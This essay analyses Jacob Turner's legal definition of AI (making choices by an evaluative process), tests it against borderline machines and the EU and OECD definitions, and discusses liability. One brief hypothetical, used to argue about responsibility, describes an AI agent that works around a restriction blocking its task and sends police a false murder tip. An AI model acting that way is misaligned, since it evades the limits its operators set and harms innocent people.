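# Jacob Turner's definition of artificial intelligence and his case that it poses new legal problems

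## How Turner defines artificial intelligence, and the Nevada law he learned from

Jacob Turner, an English barrister, argues in *Robot Rules* (Turner, 2019) that existing law is only partly equipped to handle the problems artificial intelligence (AI) raises, and that nobody can write workable rules for AI without first defining it. For legal purposes, he defines AI as a non-natural entity's ability "to make choices by an evaluative process". He chose much of that wording to avoid faults he found in earlier definitions. His most instructive example is a Nevada definition, written for self-driving cars, that lasted two years.

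Turner practises at Fountain Court Chambers in London. According to his profile there, *Jacob Turner*, he joined the Bar in 2016, after working as a solicitor-advocate and then as judicial assistant to Lord Mance, a judge of the UK Supreme Court. He helped Mance prepare a ten-minute speech for a 2016 conference on the future of law, and they chose AI regulation as the topic. Turner told The Jewish Chronicle, which dates the request for the speech to 2015, that he had found very little published on the subject. The speech grew into the book, which came out in 2018 with a copyright date of 2019. He has since represented Stephen Thaler in a UK Supreme Court case about whether anyone can patent an invention that an AI system devised.

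### Why a lawyer needs a definition

Computer scientists have managed without an agreed definition of AI. A Stanford University panel suggested in 2016 that the lack of one had probably helped the field to grow, because researchers could follow a rough sense of direction and get on with the work. Turner points out that books on energy or medicine do not usually open with a chapter defining their subject, and that most people understand irony or happiness without being able to define it. The term's meaning also shifts, because people tend to call a process AI while they do not understand it and ordinary software once they do, which researchers call the "AI effect".

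Lawmakers, however, need to define AI so that people can tell beforehand whether a rule about it will apply. Turner contrasts this with the approach of Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, who in 1964 gave up on defining hardcore pornography and wrote instead, "I know it when I see it". That may be enough for a judge with the film in front of him, but it is not much help to a manufacturer deciding what to build.

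The principle behind this comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whose book *The Morality of Law* set out eight conditions for a legal system. Laws must be general, public, forward-looking, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must enforce them as written. Turner relies on two of these conditions, publicity and clarity. People can adjust their conduct only to a standard that they can find and understand. If they cannot tell what a law covers, it cannot guide them, and it becomes a tool for whoever has the power to apply it. Fuller described a weary draftsman at two in the morning, afraid that his wording will bring people into court over things nobody meant the law to cover, and wondering "for how long must I go on rewriting it?" Turner illustrates the danger with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose protagonist dies for a crime that nobody explains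 to him.

Courts apply open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" every day, and if they can deal with harm from software under the ordinary law of negligence, no one has to decide whether the software was AI. A definition becomes necessary once a legislature attaches special duties or rights to AI as such. Turner thinks legislatures should do that because he thinks AI differs from earlier technology in ways the ordinary law cannot handle. His case for a definition therefore depends partly on that claim.

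### Nevada's definition and its replacement

In 2011 Nevada defined artificial intelligence, for its legislation on self-driving cars, as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Turner objects that this definition was both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), a paper on what legal definitions have to achieve, calls a definition over-inclusive if it includes cases that do not need regulating, given the regulation's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that should be covered. Because both faults depend on that purpose, the same wording can work in one statute and fail in another.

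The first fault in Nevada's definition is that, read literally, it counts automatic headlights as artificial intelligence, though they were not what worried people about driverless cars. A driver who notices the dusk and switches on the headlights is engaging in human behaviour, and automatic headlights duplicate the result. Turner, citing a 2011 commentary on the Nevada bill by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, observes that they use only a light sensor and a simple logic gate.

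A related problem is that the Nevada test covers human failings. People get bored, tired and frustrated, and they forget to indicate when they change lanes. None of this behaviour is intelligent, but a car that reproduced it would meet the test.

The second fault is that the definition may exclude machines that do well in ways no person would. Turner's notes cite reports of the "alien" chess played by DeepMind's program AlphaZero. A car that drove superbly by methods no human driver uses would be hard to describe as a mimic, but a law on self-driving cars should plainly cover it.

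Judges can interpret a phrase in light of a law's subject, so a court might well have decided that a statute about self-driving cars did not cover headlights. That is a poor defence of the drafting under Fuller's conditions, because the manufacturer would have had to wait for the judgment to find out what the words meant.

Nevada's legislature repealed the definition in 2013 and replaced it with a more detailed definition of "autonomous vehicle", meaning a motor vehicle equipped with autonomous technology. Autonomous technology meant technology able to drive the vehicle without "the active control or monitoring of a human operator". The new text expressly excluded many driver aids, including adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, emergency braking and parking assistance, unless one of them, alone or combined with other systems, let the car drive without such control or monitoring. Automatic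 headlights cannot drive a car, so the new definition excludes them without requiring anyone to decide whether they are intelligent.

Nevada's legislators fixed the law when they stopped comparing machines with people and described the one kind of machine they wanted to regulate. This is a little awkward for Turner, because the fix did not depend on a better definition of AI. He cannot do the same, since he argues later in the book that governments should make rules for AI across industries and not sector by sector. His definition has to cover a car, a trading program and a medical adviser, so he has to say what they have in common.

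### Measuring machines against people

Turner sees the Nevada law as one example of a wider mistake in defining AI. He sorts most of the universal definitions into human-centric ones, which measure a machine by its likeness to human thought or behaviour, and rationalist ones, which measure it by how well it pursues goals. The AI textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig has four categories, because it separates thinking like a person from acting like one, and thinking rationally from acting rationally. Turner merges each pair, relying on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. To people outside the room, that person seems to understand Chinese. An observer who sees only the acts cannot tell what thought lies behind them, and a court would usually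 be in the same position.

The best-known human-centric test is the "Imitation Game" that Alan Turing described in a 1950 paper. A questioner, using only written messages, tries to work out which of two players is a man pretending to be a woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine. Competitions now run simplified versions in which judges hold five-minute typed conversations with programs and people. One popular contest counts a program as successful if it deceives 30 percent of the judges.

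Turner objects that the game measures skill at impersonation in typed conversation. The programs that have done well at it have used tricks that exploit human weakness. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33 percent of the judges at a University of Reading event that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges an excuse for its weak English and immaturity, and it used jokes to distract from poor answers. Other programmers have added spelling mistakes. Similarly, a car that forgot to indicate would have satisfied the Nevada definition.

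A second family of human-centric definitions refers directly to human intelligence. A typical version, which Turner adapts from a 2017 UK government strategy paper, describes AI as technology that can perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Turner calls such definitions parasitic, because they depend on whatever society means by intelligence in people, and circular, because they use the word "intelligence" to define it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who favoured a definition of this kind, admitted that it added little to the words "artificial intelligence". It would also be of little use to a regulator, since even multiplying large numbers required human intelligence until calculators did it.

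These definitions persist even among lawyers who know Turner's book. Lord Hodge (2019), in *Law and technological change*, a lecture he gave as a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, cited *Robot Rules* for the point that definitions of AI generally focus on tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. Hodge saw that this was too narrow, since machines already beat grandmasters at chess. He therefore extended the definition to systems that perform tasks "beyond human intelligence". This fixes the narrowness, but the definition is still circular because both parts depend on knowing what human intelligence is.

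### Measuring machines by their goals

Rationalist definitions avoid the comparison with people. Turner's example is a formula by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It measures intelligence by how well an agent can reach its goals "in a wide range of environments". This is attractive to a regulator because it leaves out human quirks, includes superhuman performance, and could in principle be measured.

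Turner objects that such definitions suit narrow AI better than general AI. Narrow AI, in his sense, is built to reach one or more specified goals, such as translating a text or finding a way through an unfamiliar place. General AI could pursue an unlimited range of goals and set new ones for itself, including in vague or uncertain situations. Measuring success against a goal requires knowing what the goal is. That is easy with a translation program, but a system that sets its own goals also changes the standard for judging its success.

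The strength of this objection depends on what the definition is for. Turner himself said that the great majority of systems in 2018 were towards the narrow end, so the objection was mainly about whether a rationalist definition would last. Legg and Hutter could also reply that their formula already allows for generality, since it refers to a wide range of environments. But the formula doesn't specify where the goals come from, which matters a great deal to a lawyer who wants to trace a decision back to a person.

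Breadth is a more immediate problem, which other critics have raised. *A.I. go by many names* (2024) finds the rationalist approach so broad that readers cannot tell which technologies meet it. Its examples come from regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a formula to data. Some versions estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, and one called LASSO also selects which variables to keep, which begins to look like a decision. If the test is pursuing a goal well, it is hard to say why ordinary statistics should fail it. Turner's definition raises the same question, because selecting variables could also be seen as making choices.

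### Taking Turner's definition apart

Turner's definition is meant for regulation and not for every context, as Dent-Spargo (2019) notes in *Robot Rules Review*, and Turner does not claim that it captures what intelligence really is. According to the Law Society Gazette's review, he regards "artificial intelligence" as a flawed term that everyone is now stuck with. On this approach, a lawmaker may stipulate what a word means in a statute. Turner cites Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, whose words mean just what he chooses them to mean. He also cites *Liversidge v Anderson*, a wartime English case in which Lord Atkin, dissenting, used the same passage to mock his fellow judges for giving plain words a meaning that suited the government. Together, the two references suggest a sensible limit, which is that only those who write a definition may choose its meaning, and they must publish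 their choice.

In Turner's definition, "non-natural entity" corresponds to the word "artificial", which he finds relatively uncontroversial and takes to mean something synthetic that does not occur in nature. He does not require the entity to have a body. Calo has written that a robot in the fullest sense is a physical object able to exert itself in the world, and some writers hold that artificial intelligence must have a body. For legal purposes Turner seems right, since a program that trades shares can ruin someone financially without a body.

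The word "choices" in Turner's definition requires a system to have some independence, but only a little. His notes refer to the vehicle automation scale from the engineering body SAE International, which runs from Level 0, where the human driver does everything, to Level 5, where the system can do all the driving that a person could. At Level 1, the system handles only steering or only speed. Turner thinks AI may be present even there, so long as the system makes its choices by evaluation, and even if it merely advises the driver. He thinks harder questions begin at Level 2, because people then start to delegate real power to the machine.

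Some driver aids that Nevada excluded in 2013 could therefore count as AI under Turner's definition. The two texts do not conflict, because Nevada's legislators were deciding which cars to regulate, whereas Turner is defining a class that the law may regulate to varying degrees. He accepts that the more a human can oversee a process, the less it needs a legal regime of its own.

Turner defines AI rather than leaving it undefined and using autonomy as the test. The Italian legal scholar Andrea Bertolini had done something close to the latter. He dismissed the search for a definition of "robot" as pointless and treated autonomy as the feature that might justify special legal treatment. Turner replies that Bertolini then explains autonomy through self-awareness, free will and the ability to interact "intelligently" with surroundings, which are all at least as disputed as the term he avoided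 defining.

"Evaluative process" is what separates Turner's definition from the others, and he takes the idea from legal philosophy. In "The Model of Rules" (1967), the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules from principles. A rule either applies or does not. If the law says that a will needs three witnesses, a will with two is invalid, whatever the other considerations. A principle has weight, and it can lose to other considerations in one case and prevail in the next. Dworkin's illustration was an 1889 New York case about a man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The rules on wills, taken literally, gave him the property, but the court refused it to him on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. That remains a principle even though it sometimes loses, as when someone who trespasses on land for long enough gains a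 legal right to cross it.

Turner applies this distinction to machines. The abstract of his opening chapter describes the definition as "functional and legal" and centred on the ability to "take decisions based on principles". An automatic headlight follows a rule that turns the lamp on below a certain level of light. A system that decides how far to slow down for a cyclist, balancing the risk of a collision against the traffic behind, is doing something closer to what the New York judges did. In his notes, Turner classes neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data, as evaluative, and places programs that follow steps written by people nearer to a decision tree. He counts the whole of a system that combines the two as AI if the evaluative part determines the choice.

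The analogy is limited because Dworkin was writing about reasons that a judge can state and defend, while the weights in a neural network are numbers that no one chose individually and that may not correspond to any reason a person would recognise. In both cases, though, several considerations bear on a result and none settles it alone. Dworkin's distinction between rules and principles was also contested by his main opponent, H.L.A. Hart, who came to argue that they differ only in degree, since a rule can sometimes give way to a more important one. If Hart was right, a legal definition built on the distinction will have borderline cases too. Turner seems prepared for some of them, since he expects those who interpret a core definition to draw on its legislative history, the problem it was meant to solve, and even changes in social norms.

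Turner deliberately left consciousness, emotion and imagination out of the definition. He accepts that some rights might belong only to an AI system that can suffer, but he thinks the law should give such a system a higher legal status rather than deny that the others are AI. The lack of an inner life may even strengthen the case for regulating a system to prevent harm, because a system that cannot empathise with suffering could be more dangerous than a person doing the same job. A definition that required feelings would exclude such a system.

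Turner words his definition differently in a later practice note for the legal publisher LexisNexis. There he describes AI by its autonomy, meaning that it can reach decisions without explicit direction or continuing human control, and by its capacity to adapt through experience. He still contrasts AI with systems that run on pre-defined rules, but he now makes learning part of the definition, which *Robot Rules* did not. A program that weighs many considerations against each other, using scores its engineers fixed in advance, would seem to fit the wording of the earlier definition but not the later one.

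## Whether the definition would work in a statute: five borderline machines

In the notes to his first chapter, Turner decided whether his definition covers a car with basic driver assistance and a system that combines written rules with a neural network. A lawyer would have to work out from the definition's wording whether it covers a thermostat, a hand-written decision tree or a present-day language model.

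### Thermostats and decision trees

A thermostat turns the heating on below a set temperature and off above it. The temperature alone determines what it does, so it has nothing to weigh and falls outside the definition. Turner does not discuss thermostats, but he treats automatic headlights, which respond to light in the same way, as a feature without AI. A thermostat that learned when a household was usually at home, and balanced comfort against the price of electricity, would probably count.

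Many official definitions fail to exclude even the simplest devices. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Paul Weitzel surveyed a hundred laws and policies and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would make a dollar-store calculator AI. Gerke and Feldman explained how this happens in *The Tricky Task of Defining AI in the Law* (2018). If a machine has to act like a human in only one respect, most software qualifies, and so does a calculator, because it does arithmetic. Turner's definition excludes calculators because they do not choose between competing considerations.

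A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. If people wrote all the questions and branches, the tree is a rule-based system. Turner contrasts such systems with evaluative ones, so the tree presumably falls outside his definition.

That would exclude some programs that computer scientists have called AI for decades. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of MYCIN, a medical program from 1972. Its makers encoded doctors' knowledge as rules, and it diagnosed patients from blood tests at least as accurately as human doctors. Neural networks became dominant because many tasks are too complicated for this method. Nobody can write rules that recognise a cat in every possible photograph, but a network can learn to recognise cats by adjusting its weights over many examples.

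The line between rules and weighing is less clear in small programs. Suppose a clinic's software gives a patient three points for a fever, two for a cough and two for being over seventy, and refers anyone with four points or more. Several considerations bear on the result and none settles it alone, so the program seems to evaluate. But it refers anyone who meets two of the three conditions, and a short decision tree could do the same. An engineer could therefore rewrite the product so that the law no longer covered it, without changing the result for any patient. Such a rewrite becomes impractical as programs grow, since twenty yes-or-no conditions already give more than a million combinations.

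### Driver assistance and hybrids

A car at SAE Level 1, which controls only steering or only speed, counts as AI for Turner if it makes choices "based on evaluative principles". Whether it does depends on how the manufacturer built the feature. Suppose two cars automatically keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. One brakes whenever the gap falls below a length that engineers fixed for each speed. The other uses a neural network that has learned to balance the gap against the movements of the vehicle ahead and the state of the road. Only the second is clearly AI on Turner's definition, although both are at Level 1 and a passenger might not notice any difference.

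The SAE scale measures how much of the driving the machine does, while Turner's test concerns how the machine reaches its decisions. SAE places warning systems at Level 0 because the human still does all the driving, but Turner can count a system as AI even if it only advises the driver. A lane-departure warning that relied on a neural network could therefore be AI under his definition, even in a car that SAE classes as having no automation.

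Turner concedes that a hard division between rule-based systems and neural networks may be false, because some systems use both. His test for those systems is whether the network, "or other evaluative process", has a "determinative effect" on the choice. The wording suggests that processes other than neural networks can evaluate, which supports counting the clinic's points program as AI.

A bank's loan software shows how the hybrid test might work. Suppose a written rule rejects applicants under eighteen, a neural network estimates everyone else's risk of default, and a second written rule refuses anyone whose risk exceeds 10 percent. The network has no effect on a seventeen-year-old's application, but its estimate for a forty-year-old determines whether the second rule applies, so its effect there is determinative even though the last step is a rule. A statute that required testing before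 sale would have to classify the software before anyone applied for a loan. The sensible reading of the test is that the network must be able to determine at least some of the choices the system exists to make, but Turner does not say this explicitly.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It writes one piece at a time, selecting each from the possible continuations according to their probabilities. Turner's book appeared before such models were in wide use, but he treats neural networks as evaluative, so language models should meet that part of his definition.

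It is less obvious that language models make "choices". A model that shortlists job applicants or books a flight plainly does, but one that writes a poem chooses only words. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), generated content can, technically, be understood as a sequence of predictions or decisions. If Turner's "choices" is as broad as that, it covers the poem, but also the predictive keyboard on a phone. A narrower reading would exclude some uses of the most prominent AI technology.

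The term "entity" also needs clarifying. A developer may supply one model to hundreds of companies, each of which adds its own instructions, filters and connections to other software. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. A court could not tell from the word "entity" alone whether to apply Turner's definition to the model or to the system built with it.

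### Schuett's six requirements

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett thinks lawmakers should not use the term AI to set the scope of their rules. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, first posted in 2019 and later revised, he lists Turner's definition alongside eleven others. He tests existing definitions as a group against six requirements drawn from EU and US legal principles and from good legislative practice. In his judgement, the definitions are over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise. He considers it debatable whether they are understandable and practicable, and finds that they clearly meet only the requirement of flexibility, meaning the capacity to accommodate technical progress.

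Schuett does not grade Turner's wording separately, but Turner's wording would do better than the group on under-inclusiveness. Schuett points out that definitions requiring a machine to achieve its goals could exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians. Turner's definition covers that car because it requires the machine to make a choice, whether or not the choice is good. His wording misses dangerous rule-based software, such as a hand-written decision tree that sets drug doses and has an error in one branch. He could reply that ordinary law can deal with this, because investigators can find the faulty branch and the person who wrote it.

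Turner's definition is less over-inclusive than definitions that cover calculators and headlights, but it still fails Schuett's test. Schuett's example of a system that needs no regulation is a program that plays games, and such a program can easily make choices by evaluation. A spam filter also uses the kind of evaluation Turner describes. It learns how much weight to give each word in an email, and Trincado Castán observes that there may be no explanation for why a word like "visit" counts as a sign of spam. Few legislatures would want a special regime for spam filters.

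Whether the definition is precise enough is harder to judge. Schuett complains that some definitions merely replace "intelligence" with another difficult word, such as "goal". Turner's "evaluative" is somewhat easier to apply, since experts can examine how a program combines its inputs, but they would still disagree about the clinic's software. The words are ordinary enough for a lay reader, but Turner uses "evaluative" in a special sense taken from legal philosophy, which a statute would probably need to explain with examples.

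On practicability, a court could apply Turner's test without staging an imitation game, but it would need to know how the software works. The manufacturer usually has that information, while an injured pedestrian does not. Turner's definition does well on flexibility because, although published in 2018, it can cover language models without amendment, at least on the broader reading of "choices".

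Schuett would have lawmakers identify the main causes of the risks they want to reduce. He sorts these causes into techniques, applications and capabilities, and suggests combining them. His example is a law on facial recognition systems used by police and built by supervised learning (training on labelled examples). By his own assessment, definitions based on any of the three categories are precise, understandable and practicable, but all are under-inclusive, and only those based on applications avoid being over-inclusive. Combining categories narrows the law further, which leaves out more systems. A police force could escape the law in his example by buying a system trained in some other way.

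Schuett and Turner reach different conclusions, but Schuett quotes with approval Turner's advice to ask why anyone needs to define AI and what unique factor in it needs regulation. Turner thinks there is such a factor and that it appears across industries. If so, a list of uses would keep missing new examples of the same problem, but if there is no such factor, Schuett's approach is better.

### Whether any single definition is feasible

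Other scholars doubt that lawmakers can find one definition that works. In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) argue that there may be no right definition of robots or AI, because the technologies are so varied and change so fast. They want laws to regulate behaviour wherever possible. For example, a traffic law would forbid unsafe driving without specifying which cars are robots. Where the law must distinguish robots from other things, they would mostly leave that to courts, case by case. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and to treat it as temporary. Schuett counts Chris Reed and Miriam Buiten among those who consider a single legal definition unfeasible. Weitzel proposes a definition of his own, but still thinks a single definition is unlikely to be helpful in every field.

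Regulating behaviour works well when the same conduct is wrong whoever or whatever does it. It is harder to use for duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing a product or keeping records of its decisions, because a law that imposes those duties has to specify which products it covers.

Turner's best reply to the doubters comes from H.L.A. Hart, whose 1958 article on law and morals he cites. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a car, but people could argue about bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a settled core and a doubtful fringe, and that the fringe does not make the rule useless. On this view, the thermostat is clearly outside Turner's definition, the language model that shortlists job applicants is clearly inside it, and the clinic's points program is in the doubtful fringe.

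Schuett anticipates this kind of reply. He argues that vagueness is a matter of degree, that "AI" is an extremely vague term, and that leaving the doubtful cases to judges only passes the problem on to them. His argument has some force, because the doubtful cases under Turner's definition include a great deal of commercial software that scores and ranks people, rather than the few odd objects left in doubt by Hart's rule.

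How much that matters depends on the legal consequences when a court decides that something is AI. Since Turner sees less need for special rules where human oversight is closer, a Level 1 car could count as AI and carry few special duties, so a mistake about its status would have little effect. But oversight is only a rough guide to danger. A chess program can play all night unsupervised and do no harm, so a legislature that adopted Turner's definition would still need to consider risk, as Schuett does, when it decided what duties to impose.

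### The OECD and EU definitions

The EU has combined the two approaches. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act relied on a list of techniques in one annex to define AI, and listed high-risk uses in another. Schuett called the term AI an "empty shell" in that draft, because the lists determined which systems the Act would regulate. The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, kept a list of high-risk uses but replaced the list of techniques with a general test. According to the Commission, the vast majority of systems that meet the test will face no requirements under the Act.

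The EU's test closely follows the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both describe a system that runs on a machine, has explicit or implicit objectives, and "infers" from its input how to produce its outputs, which may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The OECD adds that systems vary in autonomy and in adaptiveness after deployment. The EU requires some autonomy, but a system can meet that requirement even if a person has to type in every input, so long as nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. Adaptiveness is optional, so a language model whose weights stay fixed after release still qualifies.

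"Infers" in the EU's AI Act serves much the same purpose as Turner's "evaluative process". A recital to the Act, which helps courts to interpret it, excludes systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The two definitions therefore cover roughly the same systems. The table compares how they classify the five machines. The Commission's guidelines name language models as an example of AI, and most of the other EU entries apply the Commission's general tests.

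| Machine | Turner's definition | Basis for the Turner verdict | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Outside | Inferred from his view of automatic headlights | Outside |
| Hand-written decision tree | Outside | Inferred from his notes on rule-based programs | Outside if it only executes its authors' rules; inside if it reasons from encoded expert knowledge |
| Car at SAE Level 1 | Inside if it chooses by evaluation | His own | Inside if it infers, for example through machine learning |
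| Rules plus neural network | Inside if the evaluative part has a determinative effect | His own | Usually inside; may be outside if the network only approximates or speeds up an established method |
| Language model | Inside, if "choices" is read broadly | Inferred from his treatment of neural networks | Inside |

The EU definition covers some systems that Turner's does not. It includes systems that reason from rules and facts that experts encoded, and the European Commission gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example. MYCIN would therefore probably count as AI under the EU definition but not under the one in *Robot Rules*. The EU definition also covers predictions, whether or not anyone would call them choices. A program that forecasts a city's electricity use infers an output, but it is hard to argue that it chooses one.

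Turner's definition covers some systems that the Commission excludes. One is a traditional chess program that searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote. The Commission excludes it because it doesn't need to learn from data, but it fits Turner's definition because it compares moves by weighing their merits. Programmers call the formula an evaluation function. Another is a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate power and bandwidth. The Commission excludes it as an improvement to an established method of optimisation. Under Turner's hybrid test, the system is AI because the learned part has a determinative effect on who gets the bandwidth.

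The European Commission has trouble classifying borderline systems. Its guidelines include "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI, but exclude the chess program, which works by search. They also refer to "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the medical expert systems they include. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expects to update them as new cases arise. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can rule authoritatively on what counts as AI.

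## Why Turner says AI is unlike earlier technology: the Go program and the driverless car

A legal definition of AI is only worth having if AI needs its own laws. Many lawyers doubt that it does, and Turner responds to them at the start of his second chapter, under the heading "Of Horses and HTTP". The heading refers to Frank Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge, who argued in 1996 that law schools should not teach internet law as a separate subject. Easterbrook said that many cases involve horses, because people buy them, race them, get kicked by them and sue the vets who treat them. But students who want to understand those cases should study contract, property and tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence), because the general rules decide them. A course on "the law of the horse" would cover the cases without teaching those principles.

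The history of internet law partly supports both sides. Calo reviewed about twenty years of it and found that courts and legislatures had more or less resolved some of the early questions. In 1997 the US Supreme Court applied ordinary free speech law to the internet and, in doing so, struck down part of a new statute. A year later Congress passed a new statute on digital copyright.

Turner also hears a blunter objection, that AI is just a computer program. In a talk posted online by Queen's Law (2019), the law faculty of Queen's University in Canada, he replied that this is like calling the human mind just electrical signals, which is true but leaves most of it out. This reply does not answer Easterbrook, whose argument did not depend on denying that the internet was new. To answer him, Turner has to find general legal ideas that AI strains, and he picks agency (the capacity to act in a way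 the law recognises) and causation.

### Agency and causation

At Queen's, Turner described a legal system as a constraint on human choices, which works by attaching known consequences to them. This works only on someone who can choose and bear the consequences, so the subjects of the law are legal persons, mainly human beings and companies. Everything else is an object that some person makes, owns or uses. When an object does harm, a court looks for the person whose choice led to the harm.

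A rule-based program, which Turner does not count as AI, fits this picture because an investigator can trace each outcome to a decision someone made while writing it. But a system that works by evaluation can reach a result that none of its makers decided on. It then does something legally expected only of legal persons, which makes the idea of agency difficult to apply. Causation is also difficult to apply, because the chain of events linking a person to the harm includes a choice that no person made. In *Responsibility for AI*, the book's third chapter, Turner finds the same tension in every area of law he surveys, from contract to crime: lawyers cannot settle whether to treat an AI system as a thing or as a person.

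Suppose a driver leaves a car unlocked, and a thief steals it and runs someone over. The thief's decision will normally count as an intervening cause, which breaks the legal link between the driver's carelessness and the injury. Turner suggested at Queen's that a sufficiently sophisticated and independent AI system could break the link in the same way. The victim can sue the thief, but nobody can sue the AI system, so the result would be a liability gap.

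English courts do not always treat an independent decision as breaking the link, though. In 1962 some young offenders on a training exercise slipped away at night while the officers supervising them slept, and damaged a yacht moored nearby. The House of Lords held in 1970 that the Home Office could still be liable, even though the boys had chosen to do it, because the officers' job was to prevent exactly that. A company that sells a system on its ability to work without instructions looks more like those officers than like the driver with the unlocked car.

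Turner expects courts to use every rule they have to tie AI's actions back to some human choice. He worries that this will stretch the rules until they no longer do what lawmakers intended. He does not say how independent a system must be before that happens, so his argument depends heavily on his examples.

### A program that taught itself

Turner's most frequent example is a move in the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game baffled expert commentators and the program's makers, and many people thought it was a mistake. Hours later, it proved to be the winning move. DeepMind afterwards reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. Turner points out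 that computers had been beating people at games since the 1990s, but he was struck that this one had won in a way nobody had taught it.

AlphaGo's makers first trained it to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had it play against itself, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). DeepMind's *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced a program of the same name that skipped the first step. It was given only the rules and began by placing stones at random. After three days of playing itself, it had worked out strategies that human players had not found in thousands of years. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, according to a Guardian report that News Sniffer archived.

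The program learned without human teaching. Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association found some of its judgements in the middle of the game "truly mysterious", but noticed that its openings and endgames had converged on the ones people play. DeepMind's staff had also supplied the learning method and the goal. Anyone could have predicted that AlphaGo would make a legal move and try to win, even though nobody could have predicted its 37th move. A court may care more about that general kind of prediction, because negligence generally depends more on whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm than on whether they could have foreseen exactly how it would happen.

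Turner contrasts these systems with products that stay as their makers left them. As the Law Gazette puts it, a bicycle will not redesign itself to go faster, and a baseball bat will not decide to smash a window. The contrast is too sharp for many AI systems now on sale. A language model whose weights stay fixed after release does not redesign itself either, but nobody has decided in advance how it will act in situations its makers never considered.

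Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks on the internet by itself. When a restriction blocks its task, the agent works around it instead of stopping. Along the way it sends the police a false tip about a murder. Nobody at the company told it to do that or expected it to.

Such a case would support Turner's claim about independence better than a Go move does, because it would happen outside a game and affect people who had not agreed to take part. It would give less support to his claim about responsibility, because the company chose to run the test and connect the agent to the internet. If the tip sent detectives to an innocent person's door, a court could easily identify a defendant, though it might find it hard to decide what that defendant should have done differently.

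### Chemicals, children and dogs

Turner devotes a separate part of his chapter to why AI differs from other products that change after they leave the factory, such as chemicals that react in ways their makers did not expect and engineered microbes that mutate. His definition suggests the difference, since a mutating microbe has no options to weigh. At Queen's, he similarly excluded programs that behave at random, reasoning that they have no goal and no internal model of what they are trying to do.

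That line may exclude one of his own examples, the Random Darknet Shopper. A group of artists in Switzerland made this program and gave it a weekly allowance of bitcoin to spend on illegal online markets. It bought ecstasy, among other things, and the artists exhibited its purchases. Turner uses it to show how a program can make choices that would be crimes if a person made them. But the artists did not publish its code, and Turner admits in his notes that he is only assuming it counts as AI. It would not count if it chose its purchases at random.

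A sceptic could accept the distinction between AI and microbes and still ask why it matters for liability. A company that releases a microbe it cannot control is responsible for releasing it, whether or not the microbe has goals. Perhaps the best reply is that, unlike a chemical spill, a system with a goal can find its way past precautions, as the agent that sends the false tip does. That is a reason for stricter precautions, but it does not obviously relieve the people who should have taken them of responsibility.

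In *Why we need robot rules*, an article for a legal news site, Turner compares the designers of AI to parents, whose children become responsible for themselves after a certain point. He gives two reasons why the original programmer cannot always be held responsible. First, AI is becoming more independent, and some systems can already develop new AI. Second, users increasingly shape what a system does, in a way closer to training a dog than to writing code.

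A child grows into an adult whom other people can sue, whereas a dog's keeper remains responsible if it bites somebody. The dog comparison therefore suggests that responsibility may move from the programmer to the user, but it would still rest with a human being. Parents can also be responsible for their children, and Turner's notes quote an article of the French Civil Code that made them liable for what their children did unless they could prove that they had been unable to prevent it.

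### The car that has to choose

Turner's other main reason for calling AI new is that it makes moral choices. He gave The Jewish Chronicle the example of a driverless car when a child steps into its path. The car can carry on and probably kill the child, or swerve into a barrier and perhaps kill its passenger. This resembles the "trolley problem", associated with the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five workmen on it to a track with one.

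Critics often say that such extreme cases rarely happen on real roads. Turner replies that they represent ordinary trade-offs, such as those in a hospital emergency department. A program that decides which patients doctors should see first has to rank the old against the young, and the badly hurt against those who are likely to die anyway.

It is less clear that the car makes the choice. Suppose its software estimates that braking in a straight line carries a 60 percent chance of killing the child, and that swerving carries a 20 percent chance of killing the passenger. If the engineers programmed it to treat all deaths alike, it swerves. If they programmed it to count the passenger's death as four times as bad, swerving scores 80 against 60 for braking, and the car stays in its lane. The car made the estimates, in a situation nobody had foreseen in detail, but the engineers made the moral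 choice when they set the multiplier. The car still meets Turner's definition of AI, because it weighs one risk against another.

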